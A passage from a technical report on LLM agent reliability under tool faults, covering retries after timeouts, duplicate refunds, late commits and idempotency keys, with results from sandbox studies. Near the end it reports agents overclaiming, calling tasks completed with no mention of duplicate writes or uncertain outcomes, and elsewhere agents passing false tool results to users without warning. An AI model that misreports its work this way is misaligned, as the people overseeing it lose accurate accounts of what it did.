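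An agent can also recover from a fault. If it handles 80% of faults correctly, a 10% fault rate becomes a 2% chance of failure at each step, and all ten steps succeed 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. If it handles 95%, they all succeed about 95% of the time. The damage also depends on where the fault occurs. A lost reply to step 1 of the refund requires one more read, while a lost reply to step 3 can cost 120 dollars.

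The same multiplication applies when an agent does one task many times. Yao and colleagues measure this in *τ-bench* with pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on every run, has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also has an average success rate of 90%, but its average pass^*k* stays at 90% however large *k* is. The second agent is much easier to deploy, because the team can avoid giving it the task it can't do.

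*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) extends this to a "reliability surface", *R*(*k*, ε, λ), which is the average pass^*k* when the tester rewords the tasks with intensity ε and injects faults with intensity λ. An ordinary benchmark score is the single point *R*(1, 0, 0). Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. For Gemini, the measured value fell from 96.9% under normal conditions to 84.0% with both rewording and faults. Gupta used only *k* = 2, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, so the data are six points rather than a full surface.

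Gupta also compared ReAct, a simple agent loop, with Reflexion, which adds a step in which the agent criticises its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. The samples are small, but they do not support the idea that more reflection makes an agent more tolerant of faults.

### Do loud errors do less harm than quiet ones?

Papers in this literature often claim that an obvious error, such as a crash or an error message, does less harm than a result that looks normal but is cut short, empty or wrong. This makes sense because an error message alerts the agent to the problem, and simple software can respond to it. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) points out that a retry may fix a timeout but won't fix stale information. If the output is wrong but plausible, nothing prompts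 the agent to retry.

In several experiments, agents coped better with open failures than with incomplete or incorrect data. AgentChaos found that cutting replies short did more damage than server errors and timeouts, which the agents detected and retried. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations ten times on each fault. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10.0 of the ten tests when a tool failed openly, and between 4.2 and 5.2 when it returned bad data. The lenient pass rule for timeouts probably accounts for some of this gap, since admitting an error is easier than noticing that a number is wrong.

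*ChaosLLM*, a small 2025 experiment by Iannillo, had more mixed results. Iannillo gave three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and injected each of five faults three times for every model and task. There were 225 runs in total, 45 for each fault.

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer, no warning | Timeout or error |
|---|---|---|---|
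| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled value | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong value | 20 | 24 | 1 |
| Tool never replies | 15 | 2 | 28 |

Slightly wrong values caused most of the silent errors, but a tool that never replied led to the fewest correct answers. Which fault is worse depends on whether the tester cares more about unfinished work or unnoticed errors. Runs with the hanging tool succeeded only when the agent never called it and answered from its own knowledge. This is partly why o3 had the best overall success rate, 78.7%. Results would probably be worse for tasks that write data, such as paying a refund, because an agent can't complete them from memory.

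In the largest study of quiet faults, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026, first circulated as *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*), Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarised documents and a program that ran calculations. They then altered the part of each result that mattered for the answer. When the alterations were plausible, the agents used the false content in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations.

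Agents use tools to learn things they don't know, so high adoption isn't unreasonable by itself. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions the models had answered correctly without any tool. Agents still replaced the right answer with the false result in 56.4% of these cases for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for calculations. In a smaller test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, agents again adopted false search results about half the time. In one experiment, the altered search results gave unrelated answers, such as "11" for the German chancellor's name, and agents accepted them more than one time in ten.

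Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the calculation runs in which they went on to use the false number. Across search and calculation, the final answer warned the user in only 4.2% of the runs that used false content. Instructing agents to verify conflicting results helped a little, but not enough to rely on. In tests with six models, it lowered the use of false content from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

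Other evidence suggests that agents often recover from a single false tool result. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study of how agents revise their beliefs, took successful runs on a question-answering benchmark, replaced one important tool result with a false one and let the agent continue with accurate tools. It did this in 3,175 runs, and 87.5% of those judged still reached the correct answer, usually without mentioning the error. The results probably differ from Yang and colleagues' because these agents could find the truth in a later call, whereas Yang and colleagues corrupted the tool's results throughout. For the same reason, *SSCBench* separates errors the agent makes before it sees contrary evidence from errors it makes afterwards. In the refund workflow, checking the order again helps only if the agent does so before step 3.

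Gupta's results also point the other way. When he injected one type of fault at a time, rate limits (the service refuses calls because too many have arrived) did the most harm, although they are loud. Agents passed 75 of 80 episodes with rate limits, 78 with incomplete replies and 79 with timeouts. These differences are too small to rank the faults reliably. The high score for timeouts could also be explained by Gupta's simulator, which returns the timeout message without running the tool, so a retry is always safe, as in World A.

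For reads, the claim looks mostly right if "harm" means wrong results that nobody notices. For writes, loudness is a poor guide to the damage a fault does, because the timeout in World B is also loud and can prompt the agent to pay twice. An error message on a write helps only if it includes the outcome of the write.

### How to choose which faults to test

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault experiments at least once a month, with templates for the failures most likely to affect the agent's reliability. Choosing failures by likelihood is reasonable for a service that mainly has to stay up. For an agent that makes payments, the choice should also depend on detectability, reversibility and loss.

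A team's own logs are the best source for how often faults occur, since they also include the calls that succeeded. They are biased too, because they miss faults that produce no error. To estimate how common those are, the team can compare a sample of closed tickets with the payment provider's statement.

A fault is detectable if the agent or someone else will notice it before it does damage. If nobody does, engineers may also fail to diagnose it later from the logs. The AgentChaos project reports that cut-off replies, the most harmful fault in its tests, were diagnosed correctly only 4.3% of the time, because developers tend to blame the model. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which collected 275 runs of five agent systems with known faults, also found that language models were poor at identifying the fault from the records.

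Reversibility and loss are easier to judge. The loss should include staff time and the customer's annoyance as well as the money.

The shop's unrecovered loss from a fault is roughly the number of occurrences multiplied by the share that cause a loss, the size of the loss and the share of it that the shop won't recover. The numbers below are invented and cover 10,000 refunds.

| Fault | Occurrences | Share causing a loss | Loss each | Share recovered | Net loss |
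|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear error, nothing paid | 300 | 100% | 2 dollars (staff time) | 0% | 600 dollars |
| Reply lost after payment | 40 | 50% | 120 dollars | 50% | 1,200 dollars |
| Order record gives the item's price as 190 dollars | 30 | 60% | 70 dollars | 0% | 1,260 dollars |
| Transport delivers the request twice | 20 | 100% | 120 dollars | 10% | 2,160 dollars |

In this example, ranking the faults by loss exactly reverses their ranking by frequency. A team that tested only the clear error would cover 77% of the faults but about 11% of the money lost. The double delivery is the rarest fault and costs the most, because the shop doesn't know about the loss and so recovers little of it. The figures were chosen to make this point, and another shop's could easily give a different order. But frequency would give the right order only if the other columns were roughly equal across faults,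 and for writes they rarely are.

The share causing a loss is the least certain column. It depends on what the agent does, and it is the number a test can measure. This is a reason to start with the fault for which the team is least sure of that share. If nobody knows whether the agent retries after a lost reply, the net loss in the second row could be anywhere from zero to 2,400 dollars, while the first row will hardly change whatever the test finds.

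*When Messages Go Wrong* notes that many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for a tester to wait for them. This is much of the reason to inject them, and rare faults take no more effort to inject than common ones.

A low average loss doesn't rule out a rare fault that could ruin the shop. Suppose a faulty rule update would make the agent refund every open order in one night, and the team expects this once in 20 years. The expected loss might look small beside that from double deliveries, yet the shop might not survive that night. The team should test any fault whose worst single case it couldn't absorb, even if the fault ranks low in the table.

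## What should an agent do when a write times out?

After its refund call times out, the agent can send the refund again, carry on as if the customer had the money, check whether the refund exists, wait, or ask a colleague. The right choice depends on what the payment service did with the request.

| What happened to the refund | Refund list now | Refund list later | Right recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
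| It never ran | Empty | Empty | Send it again |
| It ran and the reply was lost | 120 dollars | 120 dollars | Carry on and close the ticket |
| It is still in flight | Empty | 120 dollars | Don't send it again; wait for it to appear |

If the refund is on the list, the agent knows not to retry. If the list is empty, the refund may never have run, in which case the agent should retry, or it may still be processing, in which case the agent should not. Even a list that is always up to date doesn't show which case applies. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* separates the accuracy of a query from its finality, because a list can be accurate about the refunds paid so far without showing requests the service is still processing.

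According to *RetryBench*, a retry is justified only if the request carries an idempotency key that the service honours, or if the agent has proof that the first request ended without taking effect and can't take effect later. That proof must hold in every state of the world consistent with what the agent has seen and what the tool's contract promises. Under this rule, an agent that resends after seeing an empty list has made an unsupported retry, even if the customer ends up with exactly 120 dollars.

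The recovery controller in *Evidence-Guided Recovery* is just as strict. It uses probabilities only to choose among safe actions, so even a 1% chance that the refund is still in flight blocks a retry. A shop might reasonably accept that risk for a $120 refund but not for a $12,000 one.

### Three kinds of ambiguous write

Li's LIMBO sandbox provides the most detailed evidence on what agents do. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models from five providers, using a minimal tool-calling loop and three production frameworks (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The twelve task templates included billing customers for an invoice, rolling out software and refunding a duplicate charge, and each could be combined with any of twelve fault modes. Besides the six services, the agents had a tool for waiting and another for asking an on-call operator, who checked what had really happened and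 answered after 15 simulated minutes. Every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once.

The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate when the write had taken effect or was about to. Li counts six of the nine models as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The two weaker models are GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li reports GPT-4.1 separately because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

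| What the agent saw | What had happened | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The write ran and the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | The write ran | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | The write was in flight and landed 90 seconds after the request | 56% | about 70% |

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the write had gone through before doing anything else. If it had run and its reply was lost, they found it and continued the task. When the write had never run, agents still completed the task 99% of the time and made duplicates in only 0.6% of episodes.

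HTTP 500 is a general message that something went wrong inside the service. It doesn't show how far the request got, but agents were more inclined to assume the request had no effect. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received the error and immediately sent the email again, although the first had gone out.

When a write committed late, checking misled the agents because they looked before the commit, found nothing, and sent the write again. Of the 297 episodes in which an agent resent a write within a minute of the timeout, 69% ended in a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate.

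Nearly all of these more patient agents used services where new writes take time to appear in searches. Suppose an agent sends an email at second 0 and the call times out at second 30. The tool description gives a lag of up to 120 seconds, so the agent waits that long and searches at second 150. But the email actually leaves at second 90 and won't appear until second 210, so the agent finds nothing and sends it again. The agent measured the lag from the error. It should have measured from when the email went out, but it had no way of knowing when that was.

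Agents that never retried the write did much better. In 84 late-commit episodes without a retry, 99% ended with the write done exactly once, because the original request went through on its own. GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of its late-commit episodes (95% CI 13–42%), compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 (95% CI 51–82%). In one matched episode, a post to LinkedIn timed out. Claude checked the feed, found nothing and posted again, while Astra checked and then asked the operator.

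Li also measured how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the tool contract. For faults that an immediate read-back can resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late commits and double deliveries combined, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The difference between Astra and Claude shows that the choice of model still matters for late commits, but even Astra's 25% would be too high for a shop that pays refunds.

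Sun's *Did It Happen?*, the source of the matched-worlds design, found worse results in simpler cases. According to Li, Sun tested five models on 81 software-engineering templates, and the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. The difference from Li's 0.5% is probably due partly to the models and partly to the tools and instructions, since most of Li's services offered a way to check and every task asked for exactly-once execution. Both studies suggest that agents check more when checking is easy. Sun's study had no late commits, so it could not show when a status check stops helping.

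Smaller details of the set-up also affect whether a model retries. In one part of *RetryBench*, a lookup had returned "not found" after a timeout, no key was available and the prompt left the lookup's reliability unclear. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 93% of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%, and both retried less often, by 17 to 27 percentage points, when "retry" came first in the list. GPT-5.6 Sol never retried in 128 decisions in a similar test, but it duplicated 65% of late-committing writes in Li's full episodes. The settings differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a model's answer to a single question about a timeout is weak evidence of what it will do over 40 tool calls.

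### Why checking can't be enough

Li proves that better judgement alone cannot eliminate the trouble with late commits. Proposition 1 concerns a write that is not idempotent and accepts no key. Suppose the write times out at time *t*₀, and consider two worlds, one in which it never runs and one in which it runs at *t*₀ + δ. Reads lag behind writes by λ.

Proposition 1 applies to any recovery policy that acts only on what it observes and always completes the task within time *T* of the timeout if the write never ran. If the write did run and δ is greater than *T* + λ, such a policy will always produce a duplicate.

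The proof takes four steps, here with the refund as the write:

1. If the refund never ran, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. By assumption it always completes the task, so it resends at some moment no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
2. If the refund is in flight, it lands at *t*₀ + δ, and no read shows it before *t*₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every read returns the same result as in the world where it never ran.
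3. Because δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent resends before any difference appears. It has seen exactly the same things in both worlds and acts only on what it sees, so it resends in both.
4. The original refund then lands as well, and the customer receives 240 dollars.

Suppose an agent checks a list of refunds that has no lag and always reissues a missing refund within ten minutes of the timeout. It will pay twice whenever the original request takes more than ten minutes after the timeout to go through. Making the agent wait longer raises *T*, but an even slower request would still cause a double payment. If there is no limit on how long a request can stay in flight, no finite wait is safe, even with a better model or a more careful reading of the list.

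The proposition applies only to a policy that always finishes the job. An agent can avoid a duplicate refund by stopping and reporting the refund as uncertain, or by reusing an idempotency key if the service accepts one. The remaining option is to rely on a known limit on how long a request can be in flight. If every request takes effect within Δ of being sent or not at all, the agent can wait until Δ + λ has passed and then trust an empty list. The refund specification earlier in this report relied on such a limit, with Δ at 30 seconds and no lag.

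A limit that covers the first request doesn't necessarily cover a repeat. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* treats the two limits as separate guarantees, because an agent that applied the first limit to a repeat might declare a newly accepted request finished too early. If the second refund call also times out, the agent has to start a new wait under whatever limit applies to repeats.

### How long to wait

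Few services document a limit on processing time, and none of the tools in Li's sandbox do. An agent or its framework can assume a limit, so Li tested how well this works. When an agent tried to repeat a write whose outcome was unknown, the software delayed the repeat until the assumed limit plus the documented lag had passed since the original request. It then checked for the write and allowed the repeat only if the write was missing.

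Li ran this with four models under two kinds of delay. In one, the original request always landed after 90 seconds. In the other, delays were heavy-tailed, ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. The median was about six minutes, but a substantial minority of requests took much longer. The table shows exactly-once success and the mean simulated length of an episode.

| Assumed limit | Fixed 90-second delay | Heavy-tailed delay |
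|---|---|---|
| None (agent left to itself) | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 minutes | 42%, 2.9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 minutes | not tested |
| 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | not tested | 71%, 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |

With the fixed delay, a limit of one minute hardly helped, while a limit of two minutes solved almost the whole problem and added less than a minute per episode. A shop that knows its payment service settles every request within two minutes should just wait.

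With heavy-tailed delays, waiting longer steadily improved results but took a lot of time. Waiting an hour covered only 82% of the delays, and when a delay was longer, any repeat produced a duplicate. Li also tested an ideal policy that knew exactly when each request would land and waited only as long as necessary. It reached 99% but still took 19.5 minutes on average. Idempotency keys combined with software that attaches them reached 94% in 1.5 minutes.

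The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose, which were not measured from real payment services. An average wait of 50 minutes wouldn't matter to a customer who expects a refund within days, but it is too long for an agent paging an engineer about an outage. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* adds that waiting on one uncertain step can use up the time another step needs.

For the shop's refund, without a key, the agent could follow this routine:

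1. Read the refund list and continue with the ticket if the 120 dollars are there.
2. If they aren't, and the payment service documents a limit on processing time, wait until that limit plus any lag has passed since the request. Then read the list again and resend the refund only if it is still missing.
3. If the service documents no limit, leave the ticket open, send no confirmation and hand the case to a colleague, naming the refund as uncertain.

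A more elaborate planner may not help much. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* compared a planner that searches several steps ahead with three simpler policies on 37 simulated cases. All four safely completed 28 of them, though the planner saved a few simulated fees and used more computation.

Handing a case to a colleague helps only if the colleague can find out more than the agent could. Li's operator always knew what had happened and took 15 minutes to answer, which was long enough for a request delayed by 90 seconds to go through. A real colleague may have only the same refund list, or may answer too late to be useful. The shop should give whoever receives these cases access to the payment provider's record of pending requests.

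### When a way to check makes things worse

Surprisingly, Li found that frontier models duplicated writes more often when they could check whether the write had taken effect than when they couldn't. Across faults in which the write took effect, they duplicated 28% of non-idempotent writes that they could check through an up-to-date list, 31% of those they could check only through a lagging one, and 13% of writes that they couldn't check at all.

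When the agents had no way to check whether a write had gone through, they asked the operator for help in 87% of episodes. When they could check with a list or search, they did so and trusted the result, even when it couldn't yet show the write. Lagging reads led to duplicate writes even when no write committed late. Among episodes where only the reply was lost and the agent checked before resending, 13.4% ended in a duplicate when the read lagged, compared with 0.8% when it did not.

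The 13% figure comes from a single simulated social platform, and asking for help was unusually effective in this sandbox, so the figure doesn't justify removing the refund list. The tool should instead include an explanation for the agent of what an empty result means. When Li deleted the statements about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate on a matched set of episodes rose from 22% to 34%.

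### Retries and guards outside the model

The software around the model can also respond to a timeout. Many client libraries automatically retry failed requests and pass only the final reply to the model. When Li simulated this with up to three retries after a timeout, server error or rate limit, exactly-once success across four models fell from 72% to 50%.

If the reply to the refund call is lost, the library triggers a second payment and the model receives a normal success message. That message gives a model that would have checked the list no reason to do so. This is why the better models lost the most. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 51%, while the weakest of the four models fell from 59% to 48%.

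With these retries, the agents still completed nearly every task, used 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7, and finished in less than half the simulated time. A team that watches only completion and speed would probably leave them on. The retries did no harm when Li restricted them to rate limits and "service unavailable" errors, which in the sandbox always meant that the write had not run.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a more careful wrapper. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper checks whether the intended result is in place. If it is, the wrapper reports success. If it isn't, the wrapper resends the write, with an idempotency key where the service accepts one. If the wrapper can't tell, it checks again. The check has to cover the whole result, since a record may exist with half its fields missing.

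Mansoor and colleagues report significantly fewer duplicates with the wrapper, but their baseline agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li rebuilt the check-before-retry part and compared it with agents left to their own judgement. The rebuilt check made almost no difference for the three stronger models, which already check, and raised the weakest from 59% to 62%. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a small window for duplicates remains without keys, but in Li's late-commit episodes that window was open most of the time.

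Li's own guard does more. It attaches idempotency keys where the service accepts them, checks again after the documented lag, blocks repeat writes that can't be verified, and tells the model when an outcome is unknown. With the guard, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash rose from 59% to 76%, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%.

GPT-6 Sol created more duplicates in late-commit episodes when the guard was on. One of the guard's messages told the model that the software would check before letting any identical retry through. With the guard, Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of these episodes, down from 12%, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%. The guard's check couldn't detect requests in flight either, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

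Li thinks the promise of a check led the model to drop its own, more cautious strategy. This is plausible, but Li tested the guard's components separately only on the two models the guard helped most, so no experiment shows that the message was the cause for Sol. A team can avoid the problem by having the guard report that the refund's outcome is unknown, without promising to find out.

### What instructions can do

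Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once and reran the same episodes on six models. Duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. For the resolvable faults, most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. Since few real instructions include such a sentence, Li's main results probably somewhat understate how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

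Longer advice added little for strong models. Li gave the agents five sentences of guidance, including a reminder that a timeout doesn't mean the write failed. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved from 59% to 67%, but GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed. Asking the models to reflect after each error didn't help.

Advice can also lower an agent's success rate. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026; a different Gupta from *ReliabilityBench*'s) ran agents on a real installation of the software project platform GitLab and injected tool errors. When an agent tried to finish early, it received either a list of its unfinished steps with advice or a neutral invitation to take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points and made no clear difference for two GPT-4.1 models. In a separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, it lowered success by 7.9 points.

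In 20 runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice, and all 20 involved a rate limit of one or five seconds. Each time, the agent reported that it couldn't finish and made no further tool calls. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked. That instruction may have prompted the agent to give up, but Gupta can't tell which part of the message was responsible.

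More specific help worked better. In a later experiment, Gupta gave agents information about what had actually run and a suggested next step. GPT-4o mini then reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, up from 72, while the stronger models already completed every recoverable case that Gupta observed. Some of the gain came from lost replies, where the framework had received the number of a newly created GitLab issue but the model had not, so the message could supply it. When a refund call times out in the network, the framework doesn't receive the result either, so it can't provide this kind of help.

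*Evidence-Guided Recovery* supports the same conclusion. Two small language models safely completed 30 of 58 cases when they saw the planner's recommended next action, and 9 when they saw only the evidence. But the planner had a full list of the ways each case could unfold, which is never available in practice.

### What the agent reports afterwards

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

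Not all of these overclaims are careless. The figure includes double deliveries, which give the agent no sign of trouble. But an agent that retried a write after a timeout knew that the first attempt had never returned an answer and could have said so. In either case, a manager who reads the agent's closing note on a refund will usually find no hint of a second payment, so the shop has to check the payment provider's records for duplicates.

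The agents showed no sign of taking more care when a write was irreversible. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, in 9.6% of episodes without checking whether the first attempt had succeeded, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. This difference could be due to chance.

### Does the framework matter?

Li found that the agent framework had almost no effect on duplicates. Across faults in which the write took effect, the duplicate rate with GPT-5.6 Sol was between 35% and 37% in the minimal loop and all three production frameworks. Token use differed far more, with an episode using about 153,000 tokens in Codex CLI and 12,000 in the minimal loop.

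This seems to conflict with the MCP-Injector experiment, in which agents built with LangChain lost less of their score than agents in two other frameworks, but the two studies measured different things. Iannillo and colleagues scored the overall quality of the work under faults that were nearly all permanent, so an agent could do better by finding another way to get the answer. Li counted repeated writes after a single fault, and that count depends mostly on whether the agent decides to resend.

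The studies also differed in how they exposed agents to faults. The LangChain agents had met fewer faults than the other agents, whereas Li attached one fault to one chosen write, so agents that made more calls did not meet more faults. Li also gave every framework the same opening instructions and, where possible, restricted it to the sandbox's tools, which removed some of the usual differences between frameworks.

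Li's finding therefore covers three frameworks, none of which seems to have silently repeated timed-out writes. With the OpenAI and Anthropic models, their duplicate rates stayed at 2% or below on the faults that a read-back could resolve. Silent repeats would matter a great deal, as the fall from 72% to 50% shows. For a team about to test its refund agent, the first thing to check is the framework's retry settings, because if automatic retries are on, the framework may repeat a write before the model can choose whether to.

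## What happens when the same request arrives twice?

A payment service that receives the refund request twice will pay 240 dollars unless it detects that the second is a duplicate. The agent can rarely prevent this, because most duplicates occur without any error it could notice.

### Four sources of duplicates

Many client libraries attach a new idempotency key to every call they make. The table shows which duplicates such a key would stop if the payment service honours it.

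| Source of the second refund | Does the agent see an error? | Does the library's key help? |
|---|---|---|
| The transport delivers one request twice | No | Yes, both copies carry the same key |
| The client library resends the request after a lost reply | No, if the second attempt succeeds | Yes, if the library reuses the key |
| The agent calls the refund tool again | Usually, since a timeout or server error came first | No, the new call gets a new key |
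| Two agents work on the same ticket | No | No, each agent's call gets its own key |

The queue that hands out the work may redeliver messages too, so two agents can receive the same ticket. A post on AWS's Compute Blog warns that when two copies of an event run at the same time, each run treats the event as new. In the refund workflow, both agents would read the order before either had paid, find no refund, and pay 120 dollars each. Each would then report a single refund because it has no record of the other agent's payment.

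When the transport causes the duplicate, a better model makes almost no difference. In Li's sandbox, redelivery duplicated the chosen write in 74% or 75% of episodes for eight of the nine models, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.4 mini. In the remaining quarter, the write presumably carried a key or was harmless to repeat.

Li tested software that had perfect information about every pending request and blocked any repeat of a write that was going to take effect, but exactly-once success reached only 87%. In 95% of the 105 episodes that still contained a duplicate, the duplicate came from redelivery of a write that accepted no idempotency key. The second copy appears after the request has left the client, so only the service can reject it.

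### How a service handles a key

The payment company Stripe documents its rules in detail in Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling*. Malcolm Featonby (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains the reasoning behind similar rules in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, an article that AWS published in its Builders' Library. A service has to deal with five situations:

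1. The first request arrives. The service doesn't find the key in its records, so it stores the key with the request's parameters, pays the 120 dollars and saves its response.
2. The same key arrives again with the same parameters. The service pays nothing and returns the saved response.
3. The same key arrives with different parameters, such as 100 dollars instead of 120. The service returns an error and pays nothing.
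4. The same key arrives while the first request is still running. Stripe returns an HTTP 409 error, which signals a conflict, and the client should wait and try again with the same key.
5. The same key arrives after the service has deleted its record of it. The service treats the request as new and pays again.

According to Featonby, storing the key and paying the refund must succeed or fail together. If the service crashed after storing the key but before paying, it would treat every retry as a copy, and the customer would never get the refund. If it crashed after paying but before storing the key, the next retry would pay again.

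In the second situation, the service could instead return an error indicating that the refund already exists, which would also prevent a second payment. Featonby objects that the caller couldn't tell whether its own earlier request or somebody else's had created the refund. Stripe also marks a repeated response with a special header, which a tester can log as proof that the service recognised the repeated request.

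Agents can easily mishandle the fourth situation. The 409 looks like a failure, but resending the refund under a new key can start a second payment. The error also varies between providers. PayPal's documentation, for example, lists a 422 validation error for a refund request that overlaps with its original.

Services keep idempotency keys for different periods. Stripe's older API v1 keeps them for at least 24 hours, while Stripe's *API v2 overview* gives 30 days for the newer version. According to Nuvei's *Idempotency support*, that payment processor keeps them for fifteen minutes. Amazon Pay stores them indefinitely. An agent that asks a colleague about an uncertain refund on Friday and gets an answer on Monday may therefore have a key that no longer prevents a duplicate. For v1, Stripe tells clients to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request and to find out what happened before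 sending anything else.

Keys also have a limited scope. In an example from AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, a client sends the same key to two data-centre zones and gets a new virtual machine in each. A shop whose software switches to a backup payment provider after a timeout would have the same problem, because the second provider has no record of the first one's keys.

Stripe's v1 API saves error responses as well as successful ones. If the refund request ends in an HTTP 500, every retry with the same key returns the same 500, even if the customer has received the money. The key still prevents a second refund, but retrying won't show whether the first one went through. Stripe advises clients to look up the refund and not to use a new key until they know the outcome. The newer API runs a failed request again and returns an updated response.

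### Why a key can work where checking can't

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by repeating the request until the service confirms it. Performing it exactly once is harder. If the client sends the same idempotency key each time, it can keep repeating the request while the service makes sure that the action takes effect only once.

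Li states this formally as Proposition 2. Suppose a service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped when the batch's key arrives again. If a client resends a request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, the write happens exactly once. This holds whether the first request never ran, ran in part, ran in full, will run later or arrived twice.

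The customer is paid exactly once. The original refund request, every retry and every redelivered copy carry the same key, so at most one of them can pay the customer. The client keeps retrying until the service acknowledges the refund, so at least one of them does. If a retry pays while the original is still in transit, the original does nothing when it arrives. A late commit does no harm here because the agent never has to find out which copy paid.

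Real services only partly meet these conditions. A key no longer guarantees "at most once" after it expires, and a saved 500 error can prevent the acknowledgement from ever arriving. The policy therefore needs a time limit and a way to look up the refund when the limit passes.

### What happened when every write accepted a key

In Li's normal sandbox, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key. Li added a key parameter to all eleven, with a sentence explaining it in each tool description, and reran the experiment with four models. The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate.

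| Fault | Few writes accept keys | Every write accepts a key |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, write had run | 9% | 4% |
| HTTP 500, write had run | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout, write landed later | 61% | 9% |
| Batch interrupted halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents received a description of the new parameter but no instruction to use it, and attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault.

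The remaining duplicates come from missing or changed keys. After a late commit, agents retried the write with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Both produced duplicates because the service had no way to connect the two requests.

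Software can attach the keys instead, as Li's guard does. With the guard, redelivery caused no duplicates and exactly-once success reached 99%. Late commits still caused duplicates in 7% of episodes, probably because the guard supplied a key for the first attempt and the model supplied a different one for the retry. Li suggests that the framework fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies.

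Some models may not need this help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, duplicates fell from 35–37% to zero in the minimal loop and all three production frameworks once every write accepted a key. Li added these comparisons after registering the study's hypotheses and calls them exploratory, but chance is unlikely to explain such large drops. A bigger concern is that an organization's own tools may not accept keys. The Model Context Protocol lets a server declare a tool idempotent, but only as an advisory hint, and Li calls for a standard key argument.

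### How to derive a key

According to Stripe, clients commonly make a key by generating a long random string or by deriving it from an object such as a shopping cart. A random key works only if the client stores it and sends it with every attempt, including attempts after a restart.

Mansoor and colleagues, whose wrapper checks for a write before repeating it, compute the key from the call itself:

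*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function turns its input into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and any change to the input almost certainly changes it. The payload is the content of the request, such as the order number and the amount. The timestamp bucket is the time rounded down to a fixed interval, so the same action next week gets a new key.

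In their algorithm, the wrapper receives the key once and reuses it when it retries, which is safe. Problems arise when the software computes the key again, for example because the model makes a fresh call after the wrapper has given up. Three refund cases, using ten-minute buckets for illustration, show what can go wrong.

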